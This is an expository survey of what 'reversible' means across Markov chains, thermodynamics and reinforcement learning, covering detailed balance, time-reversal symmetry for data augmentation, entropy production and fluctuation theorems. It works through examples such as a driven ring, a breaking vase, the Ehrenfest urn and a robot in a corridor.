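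In *Temporal Regularization in Markov Decision Process*, Thodoroff, Pineau and colleagues (2018) use the reversed chain to make value estimates less noisy. They pull the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state before it, which is equivalent to replacing P with the blend (1 − β)P + βQ, where Q is the reversed chain's transition matrix and β sets the strength of the pull. The blend has the same stationary distribution as P. If the chain is reversible, the blend equals P, so the smoothing introduces no bias. With β = 1/2, the blend is reversible for any original chain.

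Their mathematics is correct, but their everyday example of a system without detailed balance, a snowflake in a cup of coffee, is misleading. A melting snowflake is still approaching equilibrium, while detailed balance concerns how a system behaves once it has reached equilibrium.

### Time-reversal symmetry in a decision process

A film of a ball in flight looks natural when played backwards, but the ball moves in the opposite direction. Reversing the ball's motion therefore means reversing its velocity as well as the order of events. For this reason, physicists pair each state with a conjugate state, which has the same positions and opposite velocities.

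Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to decision processes. Write s⁺ for the conjugate of state s and a⁺ for the conjugate of action a. An MDP is dynamically action-reversible if, for every transition from s to s′ under action a,

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s⁺ | s′⁺, a⁺).

Their example is a lunar lander. If firing the engine slows a descending craft, firing it the same way speeds up a craft rising along the same path. The action is its own conjugate here because a force keeps its direction when time is reversed. A hard impact with the ground breaks the symmetry because wreckage doesn't reassemble into a working craft.

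This property differs from detailed balance because the equation contains neither a policy nor a stationary distribution. It also differs from the agent's ability to return. Barkley and colleagues present it as an adaptation of the degree of reversibility that Grinsztajn and colleagues defined, but the degree of reversibility concerns getting from s′ back to s, whereas the symmetry concerns getting from s′⁺ to s⁺, and the agent may have no means of reaching s′⁺. For example, a falling lander whose engine is too weak to stop it can't retrace its path. The symmetry still holds throughout the fall, because a craft moving upwards at the same speed could retrace it.

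Its use is in producing training data. For each transition that the agent experiences, Barkley and colleagues add the reversed one to its memory, with the reward it would have earned. This doubles the data at no cost in further experience. They compared a standard learning algorithm with and without the extra data:

| Task | Does the symmetry hold? | Effect of adding reversed data |
|---|---|---|
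| Swinging up a pole on a cart, no friction, from images | Yes | Solved with about 50% fewer steps |
| Three-link arm with strong motors | Yes | Solved with about 62% fewer steps |
| Three- and four-link arms with weak motors | Yes | Better results early on, worse final policy |
| Pole on a cart, friction 2,000 times the default, from images | No | Solved with about 37% fewer steps |
| Lunar lander | Except on contact | Solved with about 27% fewer steps |
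| Two-legged walker, standing | Except on contact | Needed about twice as many steps |
| Two-legged walker, running | Except on contact | Not solved |

The symmetry was neither necessary nor sufficient for an improvement. With weak motors, the reversed data seem to have made the agent settle on mediocre solutions too early. With heavy friction, the loss of speed that would have made the reversed data wrong may not have been visible in the images. Hard impacts with the ground break the symmetry, so a runner breaks it at every stride, while a good lander rarely does because it touches down gently.

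In *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Weng and colleagues (2025) train a robot on pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a door, and use the experience from each task to help with the other. If the robot grips the handle and moves the door, the whole transition can run backwards, which they call full time-reversal symmetry. If the robot pushes the door closed with an open hand, the transition can't be fully reversed, because the hand would have to pull a door it isn't holding. The door can still swing back through the same angles with the robot in some other configuration. Jiang and colleagues split the state into an object part and a robot part, and call the symmetry partial when only the object part can retrace its path.

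For full symmetry, one learned model proposes an action that would reverse a transition, and a second model predicts the state that action would lead to. The method keeps the reversed transition only if the predicted state is close to the original state. For partial symmetry, the robot gets extra reward for moving the object back along the path it took in a successful run of the opposite task.

In ten simulated tasks from the Robosuite benchmark, the robot's success rate after 100,000 transitions was 0.92 with both techniques and 0.62 without them. After 200,000, the rates were 1.00 and 0.97, so the techniques mainly sped up learning on these tasks. On twelve pairs of tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World, the rates after 150,000 transitions were 0.76 and 0.66. Without the check on reversed transitions, the extra data made performance worse on the door that the robot could push shut with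 an open hand but could pull open only by gripping the handle.

None of this makes the robot safer. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their method from work that keeps agents out of states they can't leave. When the robot drops a peg and the step can't be reversed, the check discards the reversed example, but nothing discourages the robot from dropping the peg again. The extra reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so if that policy was destructive before, it still is. Unchecked reversal can also misrepresent what the agent can undo. For example, reversing the walker's falls fills its memory with examples of a robot that flies up off the floor and lands on its feet.

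## Irreversible as "total entropy has increased"

In thermodynamics, a process is irreversible if it increases the total entropy of everything it affects. Heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is a simple example. A body that takes in heat Q at temperature T gains entropy Q/T, with T in kelvins (K), which count from absolute zero. If 100 joules pass from a large block at 400 K to a large block at 300 K, the hot block loses 0.25 joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy and the cold block gains 0.333 J/K, so the total rises by 0.083 J/K.

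A heat pump can put the 100 joules back. At best, it draws 75 joules from the cold block, adds 25 joules of work and delivers all 100 to the hot block. The hot block is then as it was, but the cold block has 25 joules more than it started with, and the source of the work has 25 joules less. Restoring both would mean turning 25 joules of heat entirely into work with no other effect. According to Lord Kelvin's version of the second law, no machine working in a cycle can do this. Total entropy is also still 0.083 joules per kelvin higher than at the start, because the cold block holds 25 extra joules at 300 kelvin (25/300 = 0.083).

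The best-known form of the second law says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Here that system includes both blocks, the pump and whatever drives the pump. If a process has raised the total entropy, running it backwards would lower the total, which the law rules out. Max Planck therefore called entropy increase a "universal measure of irreversibility". A process is reversible in this sense only if it leaves the total unchanged. Real processes can approach this limit but not reach it. If the blocks were at 301 K and 300 K, for example, the same 100 joules would add only 0.001 joules per kelvin to the total.

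Whether the second law implies irreversibility depends on how the law is stated. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* compares eleven historical versions and finds only three that imply that some processes can't be undone. Kelvin's version, for instance, concerns only cycles, which return the system to its initial state, and it would hold even if every cycle were reversible.

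### Four meanings within physics

Part of the difficulty is that physicists themselves use "reversible" in several ways. Uffink distinguishes four:

| Meaning | Reversible if | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time-reversal symmetry | The law that allows a process also allows it run backwards | The heat equation, under which temperature differences only shrink |
| Recoverability (Planck) | Some process available in nature restores the initial state, surroundings included | Heat passing from a hot block to a cold one |
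| Quasi-static change (Clausius) | The system stays very close to equilibrium throughout | An explosion |
| Invertibility | The present state fixes the earlier one | Setting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before |

Rudolf Clausius, who introduced the concept of entropy, used "reversible" to mean quasi-static. Uffink compares a quasi-static process to moving a brim-full cup of tea without spilling any. The name makes some sense, because a gas compressed very gently by a piston can usually expand again along almost the same path. But a slow process can still be impossible to undo. A charged capacitor that discharges through a very large resistance stays arbitrarily close to equilibrium, yet its energy ends up as heat. Conversely, a frictionless pendulum is far from equilibrium for most of its swing, but returns to its starting state every period.

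In Landauer's principle, which concerns the heat released by erasing information, "reversible" means invertible. Invertibility is different from time-reversal symmetry. The motion of a clock's second hand is invertible because the hand's current position determines where it was a second ago, but a law that lets hands move only clockwise is not symmetric under time reversal.

Planck used separate German words for two of these meanings, *umkehrbar* for very slow processes and *reversibel* for recoverable ones. The English translation of his textbook used "reversible" for both. Near the end of his life, Planck complained that people still defined an irreversible process as one that can't run in the opposite direction. He objected that such a process might still be undone in some other way.

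Uffink identifies three differences between Planck's recoverability and time-reversal symmetry:

- Recovery only requires getting the initial state back, by any route. Time reversal retraces every step in the opposite order.
- Recovery has to be complete. The surroundings, including any equipment used, must also end up as they began.
- The recovery process must be available in the actual world. For time-reversal symmetry, it is enough that the theory allows the reversed process. Celestial mechanics is symmetric even though the sun never rises in the west.

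Recovery is easier than reversal in that the system can return by any route, but harder in that a process that returns it must actually be available, so neither property implies the other. The second hand of an ideal clock returns to its starting position every minute, although the law governing it is asymmetric in time. Uffink gives the opposite example of a particle drifting through an otherwise empty universe. Newton's laws would equally allow it to drift the other way, but it never comes back because it has nothing to bounce off.

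Planck's meaning is close to the agent's, but it requires more to be restored. A van that drives round the block has not recovered its initial state by his standard until its exhaust has been turned back into petrol. Planck also allows any means available in nature, while an agent has only its own actions. Uffink distinguishes three senses of "possible" in this literature: allowed by a theory, available in nature, and available to us. The agent's recoverability uses the third sense, with "us" narrowed to one agent. Physicists generally see dependence on human abilities as a drawback in a law of nature, but working out what a robot can put right requires a definition that depends on the robot's abilities.

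Planck also had trouble deciding what counts as the surroundings. Restoring literally all of nature would include undoing the Earth's rotation in the meantime, so Uffink suggests counting only the bodies that interacted with the system. Even then, compressing a gas takes work, perhaps from a falling weight. Planck had overlooked this when he argued that gentle compression leaves other bodies unchanged. After his translator raised the problem, he added a footnote saying that moving a weight is not an internal change. A modeller who leaves the fuel gauge out of an agent's state makes a similar choice about which changes to count.

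### The objections of Loschmidt and Zermelo

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann argued that molecular collisions in a thin gas must increase its entropy. But the laws governing those collisions are symmetric in time, and two objections showed that these laws alone can't produce a one-way law.

In 1876, Josef Loschmidt objected that for every motion that raises entropy, Newton's laws allow another that lowers it. If a gas has spread from one corner through a box and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the gas retraces its path and gathers in that corner again. Loschmidt's argument required only that the laws allow the reversed motion. Kelvin made a similar argument, and also discussed how one might actually turn the molecules round, with what he called "molecular cricket bats".

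Ernst Zermelo based his 1896 objection on a theorem by Henri Poincaré. An isolated mechanical system with fixed energy in a finite space will, from almost any starting state, eventually return as close to that state as one likes. If the system's entropy has risen, the entropy must therefore fall again.

A toy model by Mark Kac illustrates both objections. A white ball sits at each of 1,000 positions around a ring, and 100 of the gaps between positions are marked at random. At each step, every ball moves one position clockwise, and any ball that crosses a marked gap switches between white and black. After one step, 900 balls are white. After ten steps, about 550 are, and the mixture then stays close to half and half for hundreds of steps.

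If the balls now move anticlockwise for as many steps as they have taken, they all end up white again, as Loschmidt would expect. If they keep moving clockwise instead, they are all white again at step 1,000, as Zermelo would expect. By then each ball has crossed all 100 marked gaps, so it has changed colour an even number of times.

Boltzmann replied to Loschmidt that entropy increase is a matter of probability. The reversed states exist, but they make up a tiny fraction of the states that look the same to an observer. The ring has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible colourings, and exactly one turns all white after ten clockwise steps. Someone picking a half-and-half colouring at random would have no realistic chance of finding it.

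Boltzmann replied to Zermelo that the gas will return, but only after an unimaginably long time. Kac's ring is misleading here because its simple motion repeats after at most 2,000 steps. The return-time rule is a better guide. It says that the average wait is one divided by the probability of the state. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and the probability that all of them are in the left half is one in a number with about eight billion billion digits.

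These replies explain why we don't see entropy fall, but not why it was lower in the past. Suppose the game with twenty coins has been running for a very long time and the row now shows seventeen heads. The next roll has a 17 in 20 chance of leaving sixteen. But the settled chain looks the same run backwards, so the chance that it showed sixteen heads one roll ago is also 17 in 20. Counting microstates therefore suggests that entropy was higher before as well as after. To get a one-way increase, we also have to assume that the row started from all heads or, in the real world, that the universe began with very low entropy.

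Uffink thinks the problem of avoiding the two objections is still unsolved, but he proposes a way to make it less pressing. He argues that the second law of classical thermodynamics has nothing to do with the arrow of time, so there is no need to find a quantity in mechanics that can only increase. In his view, the asymmetry lies in a more basic assumption, that isolated systems settle into equilibrium and stay there. This may remove the conflict between mechanics and the second law, but it leaves the spreading of the gas unexplained.

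### Comparing a path with its reverse

Boltzmann's statistical argument now has an exact form that applies to individual runs of an experiment. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation* (1999), considers a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. The walls conduct heat, and the surroundings are a heat bath, large enough to stay at one temperature. In the forward process, the gas starts in equilibrium and the piston moves in at a steady rate. In the reverse process, the gas starts in equilibrium at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same rate.

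A path is the complete history of the molecules during one run. The reversed path goes through the same positions in the opposite order, with opposite velocities. Crooks assumes that the two are related by

P(path, given its start) / P(reversed path, given its start) = exp(q/kT),

where q is the heat that the gas releases into the bath along the path, T is the bath's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The bath gains entropy q/T, so the exponent is this gain in units of k. To get the full probability of each path, we also multiply by the probability of its starting state. This adds a term for the change in the gas's own entropy, which gives

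P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(ω),

where ω is the total entropy produced along the path, in units of k.

A path that produces one unit of entropy is therefore 2.7 times as probable as its reverse, and a path that produces ten units is 22,000 times as probable. Everyday events produce far more. When a one-kilogram vase falls 80 centimetres and breaks, roughly 8 joules become heat. At room temperature, this produces about 2 × 10²¹ units of entropy, so the odds against the reverse process are about e to the power of 2 × 10²¹.

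Adding up all the paths that produce the same amount of entropy gives the fluctuation theorem:

P_F(ω) / P_R(−ω) = exp(ω).

P_F and P_R are the probabilities of producing a given amount of entropy, ω, in the forward and reverse processes. The average of exp(−ω) over many forward runs is therefore exactly 1. Since exp(−ω) is never less than 1 − ω, the average of ω can't be negative, which is the second law for averages.

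A single run can still lower the total entropy. Suppose a process is its own reverse and always changes the total entropy by either +2 or −2 units. By the fluctuation theorem, the increase is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the decrease, so their probabilities are about 88% and 12%, and the average change is about +1.5. Seifert (2012), in *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines*, notes that some physicists have called entropy-lowering runs violations of the second law, but he considers this unfair to classical thermodynamics, which ignores fluctuations. The probability of such a run typically falls exponentially with the size of the system, which is why nobody sees a broken vase reassemble itself.

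Experimenters can test the theorem on single molecules by measuring work instead of entropy. If W is the work done on the system and ΔF is the change in its free energy, then ω is (W − ΔF)/kT. ΔF is also the least work that could bring about the same change at a fixed temperature. According to *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025), an experiment in 2005 confirmed the theorem by unfolding and refolding a hairpin-shaped RNA molecule with optical tweezers, which use laser light to hold tiny objects. The theorem also lets experimenters measure ΔF without pulling infinitely slowly. The work done in unfolding and the work recovered in refolding are equally likely to equal ΔF, so experimenters can find ΔF where the two distributions cross.

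Crooks's assumption about paths is easy to confuse with detailed balance, which concerns the probabilities of moving between states, whatever path the system takes. If every small step satisfies detailed balance for the energies at that moment, the assumption holds for the whole path, even while the system is driven out of equilibrium. Crooks illustrates this with a simulated particle that moves around a ring by the Metropolis rule, over an energy landscape that shifts one position to the right every eight steps. Each move satisfies detailed balance for the current landscape, but the particle never reaches equilibrium because the landscape keeps moving. The fluctuation theorem held exactly, even for short runs in which the distribution of work was very uneven.

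*Fluctuation Theorems* (2007), a review, describes such results as measuring how irreversibility arises from reversible equations of motion. They do, but they don't fully answer Loschmidt's objection, because the direction of time still comes from the choice of starting conditions, as it did in Boltzmann's replies. In the piston experiment, both processes start in equilibrium and the piston moves afterwards. If the gas instead started in the exact velocity-reversed state left by an earlier compression, it would retrace that compression and the theorem would not apply.

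### The entropy production rate of a chain

The same comparison of paths works for any settled Markov chain in which every possible step is also possible in reverse. Ye and Qian (2018), in *Stochastic Dynamics II*, use it to derive the chain's entropy production rate. The probability that the chain visits x₀, x₁ and so on up to xₙ is

π(x₀) P(x₀, x₁) P(x₁, x₂) … P(xₙ₋₁, xₙ),

and the probability that it visits the same states in the opposite order is

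π(xₙ) P(xₙ, xₙ₋₁) … P(x₂, x₁) P(x₁, x₀).

The logarithm of their ratio is ln π(x₀) − ln π(xₙ), plus a term ln[P(x, y)/P(y, x)] for each step from x to y. The first two terms cancel on average, because a settled chain has the same distribution at the start and the end. Every step contributes the same amount on average, so the rate per step is

σ = the sum over all x and y of π(x)P(x, y) ln[P(x, y)/P(y, x)].

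To see when σ is zero, write J(x, y) for the flow π(x)P(x, y). Replacing the ratio of probabilities with the ratio of flows doesn't change the sum, because the extra π terms cancel on average as before. Grouping each step with its reverse then gives

σ = the sum over all pairs of states of [J(x, y) − J(y, x)] × ln[J(x, y)/J(y, x)].

Both factors are positive if the flow from x to y is the larger one and negative if it is the smaller, so their product is positive unless the flows are equal, in which case it is zero. The rate is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when every pair of flows balances, which is detailed balance. *Entropy production rate and time-reversibility for general jump diffusions* (2025) proves the same equivalence for processes that combine continuous random motion with sudden jumps.

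The rate also measures how quickly an observer can tell which way a recording is running. The table gives the number of steps after which the odds in favor of the correct direction average 100 to 1, for an observer who starts at even odds. The average is taken over the logarithm of the odds.

| Chain | σ per step | Steps to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The draughty door | 0 | Never |
| Walker on a ring of six, 50% clockwise | 0 | Never |
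| The same walker, 60% clockwise | 0.081 | 57 |
| The same walker, 90% clockwise | 1.76 | 3 |
| Second hand of a clock | Infinite | 1 |

The second hand has an infinite rate because its reverse steps have probability zero, so a single anticlockwise step settles the matter.

Entropy production is different from randomness. The 50% walker is the least predictable chain on the ring but has an entropy production rate of zero, while the second hand is perfectly predictable and has an infinite rate. Ye and Qian therefore treat the randomness a chain generates per step as a separate quantity.

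They also write the rate as a sum over loops, which measures how far a chain is from passing Kolmogorov's test. For the walker who steps clockwise 60% of the time, each clockwise step is 1.5 times as probable as its reverse. A lap takes six steps, so clockwise laps are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, times as common as anticlockwise ones. Each clockwise lap produces ln 11.4, or about 2.4, units of entropy, and each anticlockwise lap removes the same amount.

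A settled chain can go on producing entropy even though its distribution no longer changes. The walker is equally likely to be at any of the six positions at every step, so the entropy of that distribution stays at ln 6. *Information Entropy Production of Spatio-Temporal Maximum Entropy Distributions* (Cofré and Maldonado, 2015) explains that production and outflow balance in a steady state. Whether anything physical flows out depends on what the chain describes.

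### When the rate is physical entropy

The rate σ is physical entropy production if each transition obeys local detailed balance. This means that the logarithm of P(x, y)/P(y, x) must equal the entropy, in units of k, that the step from x to y adds to the surroundings. With a single heat bath, this entropy is the heat released divided by kT. *On and beyond entropy production* (2007) traces the relation to the time-reversal symmetry of the microscopic dynamics. *Entropy Production for Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (2022) introduces it as an explicit assumption, which is needed to interpret σ ≥ 0 as the second law.

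Despite its name, local detailed balance doesn't require the whole chain to satisfy detailed balance. Seifert's main example is a microscopic particle in water that a constant force pushes round a ring. If the particle moves like the 60% walker and its steps obey the relation, each clockwise step releases 0.41 kT of heat into the water and each anticlockwise step absorbs the same amount. The average release is 0.081 kT per step, which matches σ. Seifert calls this "housekeeping heat", because the force has to keep supplying the energy to maintain the steady state.

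A robot that patrols six rooms with the same probabilities has the same σ, but its σ is unrelated to its heat output. If each move uses 50 joules from the battery and all of it ends up as heat at 300 K, the robot produces about 1.2 × 10²² units of entropy per move, whereas σ is 0.081. Nearly all of this entropy comes from the motors and the battery, which are not included in the list of rooms.

The relation can also fail for systems that physicists describe in more detail. *Response theory* (2020) notes that it fails if the surroundings are themselves out of equilibrium, or if the system interacts with them too strongly. *Thermodynamic bounds and symmetries in first-passage problems of fluctuating currents* (2025) adds that the standard formula applies only to variables that keep their sign when time runs backwards, which includes positions but not velocities. For example, a record of a planet's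 position alone shows it moving in only one direction, like a second hand, so the formula gives an infinite rate of entropy production. But the orbit produces almost no entropy, because the planet could just as well orbit the other way if its velocity were reversed.

Magnetic fields cause a related problem, since they also change sign under time reversal. *Classicality, Markovianity and local detailed balance from pure state dynamics* (2022) points out that when time-reversal symmetry is broken, a system can have net flows between its states even in equilibrium. The formula would then give a positive rate of entropy production for a system that produces none.

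If local detailed balance doesn't hold, or nobody has reason to think it does, σ is still a valid measure of statistical asymmetry. Seifert notes that many of the fluctuation theorems are formally true of any Markov process, whether or not its quantities represent heat or work. Cofré and Maldonado use σ this way to study networks of neurons. They call it "information entropy production", and it measures how different a record of the neurons' firing would look in reverse, not how much heat the brain gives off.

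Even this statistical quantity can be hard to estimate. If each of 100 neurons fires or stays silent in each 20-millisecond interval, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, but two hours of recording contain only 360,000 intervals. Cofré and Maldonado therefore fit a simplified model to selected statistics of the recording and calculate the rate from the model. If those statistics describe only which neurons fire together, and not the order in which they fire, the fitted model has a rate of zero, no matter how much the statistics of the real activity would change if the recording were played backwards.

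## Which meaning implies which: worked examples that separate them

For a stationary Markov chain, detailed balance and zero entropy production are the same condition. Whether the chain, or an agent acting in it, can return to an earlier state is a separate question. The examples of a ring, a vase, a pair of urns and a corridor show how much the answers can differ.

### A driven ring

A token moves round three positions, A, B and C. At each step it goes clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. The three positions are interchangeable, so the stationary distribution gives each a probability of one third.

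The transition probabilities multiply to 0.9³ = 0.729 clockwise round the loop and 0.1³ = 0.001 anticlockwise, so the ring fails Kolmogorov's test and detailed balance does not hold. The entropy production rate is (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 = 1.76 nats per step, the same as for the 90% walker on the ring of six. (A nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural and k is 1.) Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, a study of how animals move, derive the matching formula for a ring in continuous time. It contains only the forward and reverse rates, so the result does not depend on the number of positions.

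Yet the token always comes back, after three steps on average. This follows from the return-time rule, which probabilists call Kac's formula. Mark Kac's *On the notion of recurrence in discrete stochastic processes* (1947) discusses return times for stationary random processes, which include settled Markov chains. In a run of 3,000 steps, the token spends about 1,000 steps at A. The gaps between visits to A fill the run, so they average three steps. The argument doesn't depend on direction, so a token that went either way with equal probability would also take three steps on average to return.

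A bias in direction affects how reliably the token returns. If p is the probability of a clockwise step, the token returns within three steps with probability 1 − p(1 − p). That is 75% for a token equally likely to step either way, 91% for the driven ring and 100% for a token that only moves clockwise. The token is therefore more likely to return within three steps when a film of the ring is easier to tell from its reverse.

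If the token is a particle that a force pushes through water, as in Seifert's example, a clockwise lap returns it to its starting point but adds 3 × ln 9, or about 6.6, nats of entropy to the water.

### A vase that breaks

A vase stands in a busy hallway. Each minute there is a 1% chance that someone knocks it over and breaks it, and nobody ever repairs it. The chain has two states, "intact" and "broken", and the stationary distribution puts all the probability on "broken". Detailed balance then requires

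π(intact) × 0.01 = π(broken) × 0,

which is 0 × 0.01 = 1 × 0. Both sides are zero, so detailed balance holds. A film of the settled chain shows fragments lying on a floor, and it looks the same in either direction. The entropy production rate is also zero. But the vase can't come back, and the fall that broke it produced something like 2 × 10²¹ nats of physical entropy. The chain passes the test because the only interesting event is over by the time it settles.

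Many textbooks and courses exclude this case by definition. The Cambridge course notes *Time reversal*, Samy T.'s Purdue University lectures *Markov chains*, and Chen's San José State University lecture *Time-reversible Markov chains* all reserve "reversible" for irreducible chains. The Cambridge notes use "detailed balance" for the equations, which a chain can satisfy without being irreducible. By the Cambridge definitions, the vase is in detailed balance but isn't reversible.

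Requiring irreducibility rules out the trivial case but still allows one that is almost as bad. Suppose a broken vase now has a one-in-a-million chance each minute of being repaired. The chain is irreducible because it can go from either state to the other. The vase's stationary probability of being intact is 1/10,001, and the flows balance, with breakages and repairs each occurring at a rate of almost exactly one per million minutes.

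They would balance whatever the numbers, because every irreducible two-state chain satisfies detailed balance. Let a be the probability of going from state 1 to state 2, and b the probability of going back. One step leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so

π₁ = π₁(1 − a) + π₂b.

Subtracting π₁(1 − a) from both sides leaves π₁a = π₂b, which is detailed balance.

Once the vase is broken, the average wait for a repair is a million minutes, or nearly two years. Kac's formula gives a much shorter average return time to "intact", 10,001 minutes or about a week, because it measures returns that start with the vase intact. In 99% of cases the vase is still intact a minute later, which counts as a return after one step. In the other 1% it breaks, and the return takes 1,000,001 minutes on average. The average over all cases is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,001 = 10,001 minutes.

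Whether detailed balance holds also depends on how finely the modeller divides the system into states. Vastola and Rajan concede that an animal's behaviour would be reversible if they divided it into only two states, such as "active" and "inactive", and that a very fine division would probably make it irreversible. The same can happen with the vase. Suppose we add a third state, "at the restorer's", which the vase passes through on its way from the floor to the shelf. The vase now goes round a loop in one direction, so detailed balance fails. A film of the process run backwards would show an intact vase going to the restorer and coming home in fragments. Yet the vase is no easier or harder to repair than it was under the two-state description.

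### The Ehrenfest urn

In 1907 Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed a toy model of how a gas approaches equilibrium. Balls are divided between two urns, and at each step someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. This is the same process as the game with the coins and the die, here with 100 balls.

*Irreversibility and randomness* (Dekkers and Landsman, 2025) describes the model at two levels. The microscopic description lists which urn each ball is in. Its 2¹⁰⁰ states are equally probable in the long run, and every possible move has the same probability, 1/100, as the move that reverses it, so detailed balance holds. The macroscopic description gives only the number of balls in the first urn. It also satisfies detailed balance because its states form a line, as they do for the number of heads.

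Now suppose all 100 balls start in the first urn. On average, the excess over an even split shrinks by 2% at each step, so the average number of balls in that urn after t steps is 50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ. That is about 68 after 50 steps, 57 after 100 and 51 after 200. Define the entropy as the logarithm of the number of arrangements with a given count. It rises from 0 to about 60 nats in the first 50 steps, and its maximum, at an even split, is 66.8 nats.

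Single runs could behave very differently from their average. Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani (2019), in *Irreversibility and typicality*, argue that physics has to explain why a single hot pot cools, and that the average behaviour of many pots doesn't explain this. They simulated urns with up to a million balls, starting with 90% of them on one side, and single runs stayed very close to the average curve. They also prove that as the number of balls grows, the probability that a run stays close to the curve throughout the period they consider tends to 1. The margin they allow shrinks as a fraction of the number of balls, and the period grows in proportion to that number.

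Dekkers and Landsman want to identify which individual runs behave this way. In a variant of the model, they show that every algorithmically random run does. Roughly, these are the runs with no pattern that a computer program could detect. They consider this condition sufficient but much stronger than necessary. Nearly all runs meet it, although nobody can explicitly write one down.

*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) stresses that the urn's irreversibility doesn't come from its dynamics, which are "perfectly reversible". It depends on the starting condition and on having many balls. With only two balls, both are back in the first urn every four steps on average, and nobody would call that irreversible.

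Detailed balance even fixes how strongly the odds favour the rise. Multiplying its equations along a path from x to y gives

P(path, given a start at x) / P(reversed path, given a start at y) = π(y)/π(x).

For a path from "all in the first urn" to an even split, the right-hand side is the number of ways to split 100 balls evenly, about 10²⁹. Its natural logarithm, 66.8, is the entropy gained. Given its starting state, any such path is therefore about 10²⁹ times as probable as the reversed path given its own starting state. A recording made once the urns have reached equilibrium shows no such bias, because the balls are also about 10²⁹ times as likely to be evenly split as to be all in the first urn, and the two factors cancel.

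Dekkers and Landsman also separate irreversibility from an arrow of time, which they think the literature on Boltzmann's equation has often confused. The average curve is irreversible in the sense that, played backwards, it shows an imbalance growing, which contradicts the equation for its decay. But the equation doesn't pick out a direction of time, because an imbalance found in a long-settled urn was on average smaller both before and after that moment, as with the row of seventeen heads.

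By Kac's formula, the mean return time to "all in the first urn" is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. At a billion moves a second, this is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. As in the vase example, a mean return time can mislead. *Recurrence times for the Ehrenfest model* (1951) makes the related point that the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so these two figures alone don't establish that a long wait is likely. With 100 balls, though, a long wait is likely. About 1% of runs return before the urns reach an even split, usually because the second move puts the first ball back. The other 99% take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps on average.

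With the same urns and permitted moves, someone who chooses which ball to move can get every ball into the first urn in at most 100 moves, whatever the starting arrangement. In the language of decision processes, the Ehrenfest chain results from one particular policy, picking a ball at random. Starting from an even split, that policy has less than one chance in 10²⁷ of getting every ball into the first urn within 100 moves, while a policy of always moving a ball out of the second urn does it in 50. This lowers the balls' entropy by 66.8 nats, which does not conflict with the second law because a person moving balls gives off vastly more entropy as heat.

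### A corridor

A robot works in a corridor that loops around a courtyard. The corridor has eight positions, and at every step the robot can move either way or stay put. Here are three of its possible policies.

The first is to patrol clockwise. This violates detailed balance, as in Ollivier's ring of rooms, and the entropy production rate is infinite. The robot returns to its starting point after exactly eight steps. The second is to step each way with probability one half. Detailed balance holds and the entropy production rate is zero. The average return time is still eight steps, but the robot has only a 73% chance of returning within eight. The third is to walk to a charging point and stay there. All the stationary probability is on the charging point, so detailed balance holds trivially, as it does for the vase that nobody repairs.

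None of this changes the degree of reversibility, which is 1 in every case because the robot can undo any step with its next one. A record of the parked robot resembles a record of the broken vase, since each shows a single change of state that never reverses. But unlike the vase, which can't return to its unbroken state, the robot could leave the charging point at any time.

Suppose the robot walks back and forth along a straight corridor, taking one step to turn round at each end. Its position alone doesn't determine where it will go next, so the state has to include the direction it is facing. Detailed balance fails because the robot goes from "position 4, facing east" to "position 5, facing east" but never the other way. However, a film showing only its positions would look the same backwards.

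Barkley and colleagues give a definition that fits this case. A chain is dynamically reversible if

π(s)P(s, s′) = π(s′⁺)P(s′⁺, s⁺)

for all s and s′, where s⁺ is the conjugate of s. Here the conjugate has the same position and the opposite heading. The robot that walks back and forth satisfies the condition, while the robot that patrols the courtyard clockwise doesn't, because it never faces the other way. Both robots have the same ability to turn round.

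The table gives the verdicts for all four systems. Its entropy column leaves out the heat from the robot's motors.

| System | Can it get back? | Detailed balance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven ring | Yes, in 3 steps on average | No | 1.76 nats per step, indefinitely |
| Vase, no repairs | No | Yes, trivially | A large physical increase when it breaks; the chain's settled rate is 0 |
| Vase, one-in-a-million repairs | Yes, a million steps after a break on average | Yes | A large physical increase at each break; the chain's settled rate is 0 |
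| Urn, random moves | Yes, in 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps on average | Yes | Typically rises by about 67 nats from an ordered start; settled rate 0 |
| Urn, chosen moves | Yes, in at most 100 moves | Depends on the policy | Falls for the balls, rises overall |
| Courtyard, clockwise patrol | Yes, on the next step | No | Infinite settled rate |
| Courtyard, random pacing | Yes, on the next step | Yes | Settled rate 0 |
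| Courtyard, parked robot | Yes, by walking back | Yes, trivially | Settled rate 0 |

### What detailed balance does guarantee

Detailed balance guarantees a way back if the stationary distribution π gives every state positive probability. Suppose the chain can step from x to y, so that P(x, y) is positive. Since π(x) is also positive, so is the flow π(x)P(x, y). Detailed balance makes this equal to π(y)P(y, x), so P(y, x) must be positive too. The chain can therefore reverse any step it can take, and so can go back along any route one step at a time.

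The guarantee may be worth very little in practice. Rearranging the equation gives

P(y, x) = P(x, y) × π(x)/π(y),

so a step from a rare state to a common one is correspondingly hard to retrace. For the vase with rare repairs, the ratio π(x)/π(y) is 1/10,000, which turns a 1% chance of breaking into a one-in-a-million chance of repair. The condition on the weights is also essential. The vase that nobody repairs satisfies detailed balance, but its intact state has no weight, and the proof fails at the point where it needs a positive flow.

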